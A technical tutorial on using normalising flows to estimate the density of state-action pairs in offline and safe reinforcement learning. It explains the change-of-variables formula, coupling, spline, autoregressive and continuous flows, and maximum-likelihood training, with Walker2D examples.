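# Normalising flows as density models of state-action data in safe reinforcement learning

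## State-action data, density and unfamiliar inputs

A normalising flow is a neural network that estimates the density of its training data at any given point. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect reward, a flow can model the situations in the agent's training data together with the actions taken in them. A low density then indicates that the agent is about to act where it has little experience. This is useful in safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep agents from harmful behaviour, because learned controllers tend to fail in unfamiliar situations without any outward sign beforehand.

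### A walking robot on record

The example used here is Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. The state s is what the agent observes at one time step, which for this walker is 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles, and nine velocities. The action a is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. Joining the state and action gives the state-action pair (s, a), a vector of 23 coordinates.

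A time step lasts 0.008 seconds. At each step the walker receives one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. If the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian, that counts as a fall and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

A policy is the rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so an agent can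 test a robot's gait without moving the robot.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state), with no new trials. Whatever chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. It may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of these, and usually nobody can write it down. The approach is appealing in medicine, where a half-trained policy should not treat patients but hospitals hold years of treatment records. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) contrasts imitation learning, which copies an expert, with offline reinforcement learning, which aims for the highest return it can get and may need to depart from the recorded behaviour to achieve it.

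### Errors away from the data

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the recorded examples. Far from those examples, there is no data to correct the network's output, but it still returns a number that looks as precise as any other. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

For a policy, the damage compounds over time. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with the very favourable case of a policy that copies recordings in which every action is correct. Let ε be its error rate on states like the recorded ones, and H the number of steps. The best possible general bound on the expected number of mistakes is then a constant plus εH². If an expert could also supply the correct actions for the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound would improve to a constant plus εH. For the walker, with 1,000 steps and one mistake in a thousand,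 εH is 1 but εH² is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the episode has only 1,000 steps. An early stumble puts the robot in a posture absent from the recordings, where ε no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode.

A value function has a worse problem, because Q-learning, the usual way to train one, selects for its errors. The network learns to match the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′, recorded or not. Suppose that 100 candidate actions all have a true value of 10, and that the estimates have independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the largest, which will be about 12.5. If this happens at every step and γ = 0.99, the excess builds up to roughly 250.

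An agent that can act will correct such an error. The robot tries the overrated torque and falls over, and the fall enters the data. An offline agent can't correct the error this way because it gathers no new data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the failure extrapolation error and showed how severe it can be on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data, which only one of the agents gathered. The offline agent did much worse in every trial. When they instead supplied a million transitions from an expert, the offline agent soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's and its value estimates diverged. The algorithms they tested had no safeguard against extrapolation error, and much of the later offline work develops such safeguards.

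More data of the same kind does not generally help. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves for a simulated runner, Gym's *Half Cheetah*, which has the same dimensions as the walker, 17 for the state and 6 for the action. The return rises and then collapses during training, whether the dataset is large or small.

The overrated actions are often at the limit of what the motors allow. In measurements from *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible magnitude, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the limit. Those extreme actions fall outside the convex hull of the recorded ones, meaning that no weighted average of recorded actions equals them. If the estimated value is still rising at the edge of the data, it can keep rising up to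 the action limit.

Planning with a dynamics model has the same problem, known as model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes, from experience in robotics, how optimisation over actions finds the regions where the model's predictions are too optimistic. For example, the model might predict that an odd pattern of torques will move the walker smoothly forward when it would actually make the walker fall.

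Levine and colleagues quote a bound that shows how much small errors can matter. Suppose the policy is identical to the behaviour policy and the model's one-step predictions are off by 1 per cent in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that model and reality give to any event. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows the true return to fall short of the predicted return by 198 times the maximum reward, while the largest possible return is 100 times that reward.

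Such a loose bound proves little about what will happen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a sharper result of a different kind. It defines two transition models, such as a learned one and the real one, as exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under one model but a lower return under the other. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of candidate policies is large. But the definition ignores the size of the differences in return, which may be tiny, and the paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

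Predicted returns are sometimes accurate in practice. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), they stayed close to actual returns over 30 test episodes of Acrobot Swingup, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This result covers only one task, which is much smaller than walking.

Staying entirely within the data would rule out any better policy that lies outside it. *MOPO* (2020), an offline method built on a dynamics model, balances the potential gain from leaving the recorded behaviour against the risk of overfitting to the model's errors there. This requires a measure of how far a given state-action pair lies from the data. Where the model supplies no usable estimate of its own uncertainty, the 2021 robotics review suggests modelling the distribution of the data and keeping the optimiser within it.

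### Density and log density

A probability density p assigns each point x a non-negative number p(x). The probability that a sample falls in a region is the integral of p over that region, which is about p(x) × V for a tiny region of volume V around x. Density is therefore probability per unit volume, and any single point has probability zero.

A probability density can exceed 1. If one torque in the recordings is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, its density there is 10, because 10 times the width of 0.1 gives a total probability of 1. If all six torques are independent and each is distributed this way, their joint density there is one million.

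Flows work with the natural logarithm of the density, measured in nats. A density of one million becomes 13.8 nats, and a positive log density means only that the density is above 1. Logarithms keep very large and very small densities within the range a computer can represent. They also turn ratios into differences, so if the log densities of two state-action pairs differ by 10 nats, their densities differ by a factor of about 22,000.

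The value of a log density depends on the units of the state and action. Fourteen of the walker's state coordinates are angles or angular velocities, and converting them from radians to degrees lowers the log density of every pair by about 57 nats. A log density of −30 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other values from the same model in the same coordinates, so a detector needs a threshold. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) count a state-action pair as in-distribution if its joint density p(s, a) exceeds a chosen level c, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it falls below c.

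### Why counting fails in 23 dimensions

The most direct way to estimate a density is to divide the space into cells and count the data points in each. Ten bins on each of 23 coordinates make 10²³ cells. A million recorded state-action pairs can occupy at most one cell in 10¹⁷, so unless the data are concentrated in very few cells, a new pair lands in an empty one. The estimate is then zero for both ordinary and disastrous steps.

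Kernel density estimation replaces the cells with a small smooth bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps. It copes better with added dimensions, but the amount of data it needs still grows quickly. Nagler and Czado (2015), in *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation*, cite the example of a standard Gaussian target, where matching the accuracy of 50 observations in one dimension takes more than a million observations in ten. They also quote a theorem by Stone that, if we assume only that the density has p continuous derivatives, the error of a consistent estimator shrinks no faster than n^(−p/(2p+d)), with n observations in d dimensions. At that rate with p = 2, halving the error takes about six times as much data in one dimension and about 11,600 times as much in 23 dimensions.

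Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. It is a worst-case result, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that data with many coordinates often have a simple low-dimensional structure. The walker's data have such a structure because a steady gait is close to a cycle. The walker's 17 state coordinates follow much the same loop with every stride, and the recorded pairs gather near that loop.

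Methods that do well in high dimensions assume that the data has some kind of structure. Nagler and Czado build the density from single-variable densities and two-variable pieces, and 23 coordinates would need 253 of these pieces. *Beyond Smoothness* (2022) constrains the histogram to have low rank, in the sense of matrix algebra, which can remove the exponential penalty of high dimension. A flow assumes that an invertible network can transform the data into a simple Gaussian distribution, and computes the density from the change-of-variables formula. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, argue that flows and other generative models suit sparse, high-dimensional records better than kernels do. The argument is plausible, but whether a flow works well for a given robot has to be tested.

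### Rare, unreliable, dangerous

If the flow fits well, a low log density means that a state-action pair is rare in the recordings. Concluding from this that the learned model is wrong about the pair requires a separate argument, and so does concluding from the model's error that the pair is dangerous.

Tumay and colleagues state openly that their guarantee assumes the dynamics model's error is at most a constant times a penalty for low density, plus a fixed remainder. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but exceptions are easy to find. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, observe that some regions outside the data remain consistent with the underlying physics, and that treating everything outside the data with heavy pessimism sacrifices generalisation. Levine and colleagues describe a toy world made of a single row of cells, where the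 behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left and so seldom reaches the goal. The best action is therefore rare in the data. A learner finds the best policy if it may use any recorded action, but not if it must match the recorded frequencies.

A model can also be inaccurate on in-distribution inputs, as Kang and colleagues concede. For example, a walker's foot strikes the ground in every stride, so the recordings contain many impacts. But the velocities jump at the moment of contact, and a smooth network may predict that jump badly however often it occurs in the data.

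Danger is also different from unfamiliarity, because it depends on what happens to the robot and on what people care about. If the recordings come from an untrained policy that falls in most episodes, the postures just before a fall are among the densest regions of the data. They would score as familiar, and the dynamics model may predict the fall very well. Standing still, on the other hand, might never occur in recordings of brisk walking, so a flow could flag it even though it harms nobody. Kang and colleagues make this distinction between methods for physical safety, which enforce constraints on the system, and their own method, which keeps a learned controller where it is reliable.

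Rare state-action pairs are sometimes also dangerous. In the medical dataset that Tumay and colleagues use, most patients receive adequate support and remain stable, and cases of insufficient treatment are rare. A penalty on low density therefore also steers the policy away from harm, but only because the clinicians who produced the records mostly treated patients adequately.

### Alarm, penalty, limit

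A density score can serve as an alarm while the agent runs. The system computes log p(s, a) before each action, and if the value falls below the threshold, it stops, slows down or hands control to a person or a simpler controller. This leaves the policy unchanged, but rare but harmless state-action pairs cause false alarms.

The density estimate can also be used as a penalty during training. Tumay and colleagues reduce the predicted reward whenever a simulated step enters a low-density region, so the policy learns to avoid such regions but can still enter them if the expected gain outweighs the penalty. This assumes that predictions are unreliable for rare inputs. Where they are reliable, the penalty lowers return with no benefit.

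The strictest use limits the agent to actions whose density with the current state exceeds c. The protection this gives depends on the recordings. The limit keeps the robot near a gait that works if the data come from a competent walker, but with data from the untrained one it would allow the actions that led to the falls.

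## How a coupling flow computes the log density of a state-action pair

A normalising flow computes the density of a state-action pair through a change of coordinates. It maps the pair to a latent point with the same number of coordinates, evaluates the density of a simple base distribution there, and corrects for how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around the pair. The base distribution is usually a standard Gaussian, whose density has a known formula. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that "flow" refers to samples passing through a sequence of maps, and "normalizing" to the fact that running the sequence from data to base distribution turns the data into something close to a normal distribution.

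### Change of variables

Take a single number x, such as one torque, and a strictly increasing function z = f(x). If x lies in a tiny interval of width dx, then z lies in an interval of width f′(x)dx. Both events have the same probability. Writing p₀ for the base density, this means p(x)dx = p₀(f(x)) f′(x)dx, and so

p(x) = p₀(f(x)) · f′(x).

For a decreasing function, the slope's absolute value takes its place.

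We can check the formula with the torque that is uniform between 0.2 and 0.3. The map z = 10(x − 0.2) makes it uniform between 0 and 1, where the density is 1. The slope of the map is 10, so the density of x is 10, as before. With a standard Gaussian base and f(x) = (x − μ)/σ, the formula gives the Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The factor 1/σ in that density is the slope of f.

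With D coordinates, the Jacobian matrix J replaces the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of zᵢ with respect to xⱼ. Close to any one point, f behaves like multiplication by J, which turns a tiny cube of volume V into a slanted box of volume |det J| × V. The same bookkeeping as in one dimension then gives

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

For a standard Gaussian base, the first term is −½‖z‖² − (D/2) ln 2π, where ‖z‖ is the distance of the latent point from the origin. The second term accounts for the 57 nats by which changing radians to degrees lowers the walker's log density. Returning to radians multiplies 14 coordinates by π/180, and 14 × ln(π/180) is about −57.

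The formula requires a map that is differentiable and invertible. If two different pairs shared a latent point, its probability would count twice.

Papamakarios and colleagues show that a suitable map exists for any density that is positive everywhere and has smooth conditional distributions. The map replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. The results are uniformly distributed over a unit cube, where the density is 1, so the Jacobian determinant equals p(x). This map can't be used to estimate p because constructing it requires knowing p. But its Jacobian is triangular, since each new coordinate depends only on the original coordinate in that position and earlier ones, and practical flows use the same structure.

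### One affine coupling layer

The determinant is the difficult part to compute. For an arbitrary network with D inputs and D outputs, the Jacobian takes D passes of automatic differentiation, and the number of operations needed for its determinant grows as D³. For the walker, that means 23 passes and roughly 12,000 operations per pair. This is manageable for a single alarm, but training repeats the calculation for millions of pairs in every layer. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, which has 12,288 coordinates, D³ is almost two trillion.

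Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid the problem with the affine coupling layer. For the walker's 23 coordinates it works as follows:

1. Split x into two parts, x_A with 11 coordinates and x_B with 12.
2. Feed x_A to a neural network, which returns 12 log scales k(x_A) and 12 shifts t(x_A).
3. Copy the first part: z_A = x_A.
4. Rescale and shift the second part: z_B = x_B ⊙ exp(k(x_A)) + t(x_A), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

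The layer's inverse copies z_A back to x_A, runs the same network on it to recover k and t, and computes x_B = (z_B − t) ⊙ exp(−k). The scales exp(k) are always positive, so dividing by them always works. Both directions run the network forwards on the coordinates that the layer leaves unchanged, so the network itself never has to be inverted and can be arbitrarily complex. Dinh and colleagues used deep convolutional networks for images, and passed the log scales through a hyperbolic tangent with a learned multiplier to stop them from growing without limit.

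The Jacobian has four blocks:

| | Derivative with respect to x_A | Derivative with respect to x_B |
|---|---|---|
| z_A | identity matrix | zeros |
| z_B | M | diagonal matrix of the scales exp(k) |

The zeros are there because z_A does not depend on x_B. The block M contains the derivatives of the network and can be very messy, but it has no effect on the determinant. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here 11 ones and 12 scales. Geometrically, M only shears space, as when someone pushes a deck of cards sideways: the shape changes and the volume stays the same. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

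log |det J| = k₁ + k₂ + … + k₁₂.

One pass through the network and 12 additions replace the 23 differentiation passes and the general determinant.

### An example with one state and one action coordinate

Let the state s and the action a be single numbers, and let the layer copy the state:

z₁ = s, z₂ = a · exp(k(s)) + t(s).

Suppose the network returns k(1) = ln 2 and t(1) = −1 in state s = 1, so the layer doubles the action and subtracts 1. In two dimensions, the base log density is −½(z₁² + z₂²) − ln 2π, where ln 2π is about 1.838.

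| Action | Latent point | Base log density | Log determinant | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | (1, 0) | −2.338 | +0.693 | −1.645 |
| a = 2 | (1, 3) | −6.838 | +0.693 | −6.145 |

The difference is 4.5 nats, so in this state the model's density at the action 2 is about 90 times lower than at the action 0.5. Solving for the action gives a = (z₂ + 1)/2. Since z₂ is standard Gaussian, the action in this state is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and a = 2 lies three standard deviations above the mean.

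By the product rule, the total is also the log density of the state plus the log of the behaviour density p(a | s). The first term is −½ − 0.919 = −1.419, and the second is −0.226 for the action 0.5. Both actions have the same log determinant because k depends only on the state.

The determinant matters when comparing densities at different states. Suppose that at s = −1 the recorded actions vary much less, and the network returns k(−1) = ln 20 and t(−1) = −10. The action 0.5 then maps to (−1, 0), which is as far from the origin as (1, 0). Its log density is −2.338 + 2.996 = 0.658, so its density is ten times that of the same action at s = 1. Distance from the origin in latent space therefore cannot replace log density.

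### Stacking layers

A single layer of this kind is a weak model. It copies the state, so it can only model the state as Gaussian, and it also models the action in any given state as Gaussian, however large the network is. If the walker's recordings contain two gaits that use different torques in the same posture, one Gaussian can't represent both.

The remedy is to apply several layers in a row and alternate which coordinates each one copies, as Dinh and colleagues do. In the example, a second layer could copy the second coordinate and transform the first with its own scale and shift. For s = 1 and a = 0.5, the first layer produces (1, 0). If the second layer's log scale at that point is −ln 2 and its shift is 0, the final latent point is (0.5, 0). The base log density is −1.963 and the two log determinants cancel, so the log density of the state-action pair is also −1.963. The second layer's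 log scale depends on the first layer's output, and therefore on the action as well as the state, so the distribution of actions in a given state no longer has to be Gaussian.

Determinants of successive maps multiply, so their logarithms add. For K layers,

log p(x) = log p₀(z) + the sum of all log scales in all K layers.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to K. With more than two coordinates, designers often shuffle the coordinates between layers. A permutation only reorders the axes, so it leaves volume unchanged and contributes zero to the log determinant. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, replace the permutation with a learned matrix W, which mixes all coordinates. They build W as the product of a fixed permutation, a lower triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and an upper triangular matrix U, so log |det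 W| is the sum of the logarithms of the absolute values of U's diagonal entries. Since W is the same for every input, this term adds the same constant to every pair's log density.

The number of layers a flow needs is mostly a matter of trial and error. Papamakarios and colleagues show that D coupling layers can represent any density that meets their conditions, if layer i transforms coordinate i using all earlier coordinates and the transformation is flexible enough. For the walker, 23 such layers would be enough to represent such a density, but training may still fail to find the right transformations.

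### Feeding in the state

A flow can also model only the behaviour density p(a | s). The state then goes into the scale and shift networks as an extra input, and the layers transform only the action. For the walker, a layer might copy three torques and transform the other three, using a network whose 20 inputs are the three copied torques and the 17 state coordinates. The Jacobian shrinks to 6 × 6 because it contains only derivatives with respect to the action.

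The state needs no latent point of its own here, and the flow need not be invertible with respect to it, so the state can include camera images or a written instruction. Ghugare and Eysenbach build their flows this way, mainly to use them as policies. They write the layer with exp(−k), while Dinh and colleagues use exp(k), so the log determinant in Ghugare and Eysenbach's version is minus the sum of the k values. The two conventions describe the same family of maps, but mixing them up in code reverses the sign of the log-determinant correction.

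### Spline couplings

An affine layer stretches a coordinate by the same factor along its whole length. But to separate two clusters of torques, a map should be steep at each cluster and shallow in between. *Neural Spline Flows* (Durkan, Bekasov and colleagues, 2019) achieves this by replacing the affine map with a spline, a smooth increasing curve made of several pieces, and leaves the rest of the coupling layer unchanged.

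A rational-quadratic spline maps the interval from −B to B onto itself. The network divides the interval into K bins and returns K widths, K heights and the slope at each of the K − 1 interior boundaries. With eight bins, it returns 23 numbers for each transformed coordinate, while an affine layer needs two. Inside each bin, the curve is a ratio of two quadratic polynomials. Inverting it means solving a quadratic equation, and only one of the two solutions is valid because the curve always rises.

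The Jacobian stays triangular, but its diagonal now holds the slopes of the curve instead of the affine layer's scales, so the log determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the slopes. If the base density is equal, a torque in a bin with slope 4 gets 40 times the density of one in a bin with slope 0.1. Outside the interval [−B, B], the curve is a straight line with slope 1, so the spline adds no flexibility there. Durkan and colleagues set B to 3 in their experiments and found that splines made training updates take 30 to 40 per cent longer.

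### Autoregressive flows

A coupling layer splits the vector into two parts. An autoregressive flow splits it into D parts of one coordinate each, and transforms each coordinate using all the earlier ones:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ depend on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁.

*STARFlow* (2025), which presents an image model, likens the operation to next-token prediction, in which a language model predicts each word from the preceding text. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for the next coordinate, and the latent value is how many standard deviations the real coordinate lies from that mean. The Jacobian is triangular again, and its log determinant is minus the sum of log σᵢ.

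An autoregressive layer is more flexible than a coupling layer because the last torque can depend on all 22 other coordinates within one layer, but it is slower to sample from than to score with. Scoring a recorded pair takes one network pass, which gives every μᵢ and σᵢ, since all the coordinates are already available. Masking makes this possible by removing the connections through which a coordinate could influence its own prediction or earlier ones. Drawing a sample takes D passes in sequence, because the program must generate x₁ before it can compute μ₂, then x₂ before μ₃, and so on. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) contrasts this with the inverse autoregressive flow, which samples in one pass but needs D passes to score a given point. Coupling layers need one pass for either task.

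An alarm only computes the log densities of state-action pairs and never samples, so the slow sampling of a masked autoregressive flow doesn't affect it. Slow sampling is a problem if the flow has to propose actions at every time step.

Recent autoregressive flows use Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TarFlow, which cuts an image into patches, transforms each patch using the preceding ones, and reverses the patch order from one block to the next. On 64 × 64 pixel images, TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one coordinate (lower is better). The 2018 coupling flow Glow had reached 3.81, and flow matching, a way to train continuous flows, had reached 3.31. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still ranks TarFlow as the best flow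 architecture for sample quality and scale.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a coupling version of the same architecture with a similar amount of compute. Its images scored 50.3 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, against 25.3 for the autoregressive version. A version that could shift but not rescale scored 81.5. These scores measure samples, not densities, and images have thousands of coordinates with strong local patterns, so the same ranking may not hold for 23 joint angles, velocities and torques.

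*RoMAN-Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a Transformer flow to short sequences of robot actions, with camera images and instructions as context. The flow computes the log density of a recorded sequence in one parallel pass. Generating a sequence of 16 actions takes it about 697 milliseconds, so the paper also trains a second network to imitate the result in one step, which takes 81.5 milliseconds. The second network has 0.56 billion parameters, compared with 1.45 billion for the flow, which may account for part of the speed-up. The second network is not an invertible flow with a triangular Jacobian, so the original flow's log density describes the second network's actions only approximately. A flow for the walker would be far smaller and faster than either network.

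### Continuous flows

A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation. A latent point starts at time 0 and moves with velocity dz/dt = g(t, z), where g is a neural network, and its position at time 1 is the data point. Solving the equation backwards in time gives the inverse. The flow is invertible without a special architecture, as long as g is continuous in t and does not change too abruptly with z.

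The log determinant becomes an integral. Over a very short time ε, the point moves from z to z + εg(t, z), and the Jacobian of this step is I + εG, where G is the Jacobian of g. For small ε its log determinant is about ε times the trace of G, the sum of G's diagonal entries. Adding up the steps gives

log p(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫ trace G dt,

where z₀ is the starting point. The minus sign appears because the map now runs from the latent point to the data, and stretching in that direction thins the density out.

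The freedom in choosing g makes each evaluation take more computation, because an exact trace needs D differentiation passes at every solver step. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous flow with ten solver steps for the behaviour density. With ten steps, the walker would need 60 differentiation passes for p(a | s) and 230 for the joint density. Hutchinson's estimator needs only one pass per step because it estimates the trace as vᵀGv for a random vector v. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, so the same state-action pair can get a different score each time unless the program reuses v.

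The solver also introduces an error. For one coordinate with g = z, the true equation multiplies the coordinate by e, about 2.718, and the trace integral is exactly 1. Ten steps of Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, about 2.594, whose logarithm is 0.953. The reported log density therefore differs by 0.047 nats from the log density under the map that the program actually applied. Using smaller steps reduces the error but takes longer.

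### Five flows on the same data

Durkan and colleagues report the average log density of test data under five kinds of flow, in nats, where higher is better. The table shows results for three of their datasets. Hepmass, a set of particle-physics measurements with 21 coordinates, is the closest in size to the walker's data. The computation listed is for one point with D coordinates.

| Flow | One density | One sample | Gas | Hepmass | Miniboone |
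|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling | one pass | one pass | 12.24 | −16.99 | −10.55 |
| Spline coupling | one pass | one pass | 13.09 | −14.75 | −9.67 |
| Affine autoregressive | one pass | D passes | 12.35 | −17.03 | −10.92 |
| Spline autoregressive | one pass | D passes | 13.09 | −14.01 | −9.22 |
| Continuous | solver run | solver run | 8.59 | −14.92 | −10.43 |

Replacing affine maps with splines made much more difference than replacing coupling layers with autoregressive ones. On Hepmass, splines improved the coupling flow by 2.2 nats, while the affine autoregressive flow did no better than the affine coupling flow. Among the spline flows, the autoregressive one scored 0.7 nats higher on Hepmass and the same on Gas, and the difference on Miniboone was within the error bars. The continuous flow did well on Hepmass and badly on Gas, but its figures come from earlier work, and methods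 for training continuous flows have changed considerably since 2019.

These results make a spline coupling flow a reasonable first choice for state-action data the size of the walker's, though none of the datasets comes from a robot.

### What "exact" means

Papers often describe the likelihoods from flows as exact. For a coupling or autoregressive flow, this means that the formula gives the model's own log density with no error apart from rounding, though the model may still differ from the distribution that produced the recorded data.

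The two-coordinate example shows how far the model's density can be from the data's. Suppose that in state s = 1 half the recorded actions are very close to 0 and the other half very close to 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the best Gaussian fit for that state is the one in the example. The model then gives its highest density to a = 0.5, an action that nobody took. The value of −1.645 is the model's exact log density, but it is a very poor estimate of the data's log density. Chae and colleagues show the same failure on a synthetic distribution with four clusters, where a single Gaussian peaks in the empty space between them.

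Other generative models often can't compute even their own log density cheaply. A variational autoencoder generates data by drawing a hidden variable u and passing it through a network that adds noise. The density of x is then an average over every u that could have produced it, which is too large a calculation to do directly. A second network q(u | x) guesses the likely values of u, and this leads to the identity

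log p(x) = lower bound + KL(q(u | x) ‖ p(u | x)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the model's true distribution of u given x. It is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the log density. Programs report this bound because they can't compute the divergence.

Results from Durkan and colleagues indicate the size of the gap. For a plain variational autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, the average bound was −85.61 nats, and a closer estimate that used 1,000 samples of u per image was −81.31. With spline coupling flows inside the autoencoder, the bound was −82.08 and the closer estimate was −79.63.

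The gap depends on how well q works for each input, and this variation can make an alarm less accurate. A constant gap of four nats would do no harm, because the threshold would move by the same amount. But suppose that two state-action pairs have log densities of −10 and −12, and gaps of 5 and 1. Their bounds are −15 and −13, so the denser pair looks more unusual.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps, usually give a lower bound on the log density too. In the four-cluster test by Chae and colleagues, a diffusion model with 50 steps produced good samples, but its bound barely distinguished the clusters from the space between them. The continuous flow closely matched the true density. The test is slightly unfair to diffusion models because it compares their bound with the flow's density. Ghugare and Eysenbach note that a diffusion model can also yield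 an exact likelihood through a differential equation, but this takes as much computation as a continuous flow.

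## Training a flow on recorded data

Flows are trained by maximum-likelihood estimation, which adjusts the weights until the recorded state-action pairs have a high log density. For a coupling flow, this takes only the ordinary density computation, and Papamakarios and colleagues point out that training never requires generating a sample. The data are harder to handle, because recordings from robots and hospitals break several of the method's assumptions. Many of the resulting faults raise the log density, so they can be mistaken for better training.

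### Maximum likelihood

Let θ stand for all the weights of the flow. A training run goes as follows:

1. Set some whole trajectories aside for validation, and standardise the coordinates.
2. Draw a batch of training pairs at random, for example 256.
3. Send each pair through the layers to get its latent point z, adding up the log scales on the way.
4. Compute the loss, which is minus the batch average of log p₀(z) + log |det J|.
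5. Differentiate the loss with respect to θ and take a small step that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), compute the average log density of the validation pairs, and stop once it no longer improves.

The two terms of the loss balance each other. Suppose a coordinate has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the flow can only multiply it by a positive number c. The base term averages −½c²σ² plus a constant, which increases as c approaches zero and the points move toward the origin. The log determinant is ln c, which increases with c. Their sum is largest at c = 1/σ, so the trained flow scales the coordinate to a standard deviation of 1.

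To see what the procedure minimises, let p* be the unknown density that produced the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model is

KL(p* ‖ p_θ) = E[log p*(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)],

where E averages over x drawn from p*. The first term does not depend on θ. Raising the second expectation by one nat therefore lowers the divergence by one nat, and the average over the recorded pairs estimates that expectation. Because the first term is unknown, the loss can show which of two flows is closer to the data, but not how close either of them is.

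Because of the direction of the divergence it minimises, maximum likelihood does little to discourage a model from putting density where there are no data, which is where an alarm should go off. If the model puts 1 per cent of its probability in such regions and is otherwise right, the divergence is only about 0.01. By comparison, a density that is 10 nats too low on 1 per cent of the data adds about 0.1.

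Some recent flows for control are trained with other objectives. Chae and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random base points to recorded actions, and they compute the density afterwards. Wang and colleagues first train by maximum likelihood. In a second stage, they multiply each recorded action sequence's term in the loss by exp(βA), where A estimates how much better the sequence is than usual in that situation and β is a positive constant. This favours better actions, but the log density then describes a reweighted version of the data in which good actions are more common than they really were. The flow from before the second stage is therefore the better choice for an alarm.

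### Coordinates in different units

The walker's torso height varies by only a few tenths of a metre, while its joints can turn at several radians per second. A network that receives both numbers unscaled responds mainly to the larger one at first, and training is slow. The usual remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation σᵢ, both computed on the training data only. Subtracting the sum of ln σᵢ from the resulting log density converts it back to the original units. The sum is the same for every state-action pair, so subtracting it does not change their ranking.

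If a coordinate hardly varies, dividing it by its standard deviation magnifies sensor noise to the size of real movement, so it is safer to drop the coordinate or set a minimum for the divisor.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted flows to the internal features of image classifiers and used a different kind of normalisation, rescaling each feature vector to length one. This greatly improved detection, which they measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one (50 per cent is guessing). AUROC rose from 85.6 to 96.5 per cent for telling pictures of house numbers from a classifier's usual photographs. In their data, the length of the vector mostly reflected the classifier's confidence, which interfered with detection. The length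 of a walker's state-action vector reflects speed and effort, and an alarm needs both, so rescaling probably would not help there.

### Discrete actions and actions at their limits

The medical dataset of Tumay and colleagues records the support level of a heart pump, which has eight levels numbered 2 to 9. The recorded action is the average level over an hour, but clinicians seldom change the level within an hour, so most values are whole numbers. A density model can therefore increase the likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers, because halving the width of a spike doubles its height.

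The standard remedy, dequantisation, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each level. Level 5 then fills the interval from 5 to 6, so a narrow spike in the density would miss most of those values. If level 5 has probability 0.3, the best density over the interval is 0.3, a log density of −1.2 nats. The log density averaged over the noise is at most the log probability of the level, so training maximises a lower bound on a quantity that can't exceed zero. When the flow is in use, the noise should be fixed or averaged out, or the same state-action pair will get a different score each time.

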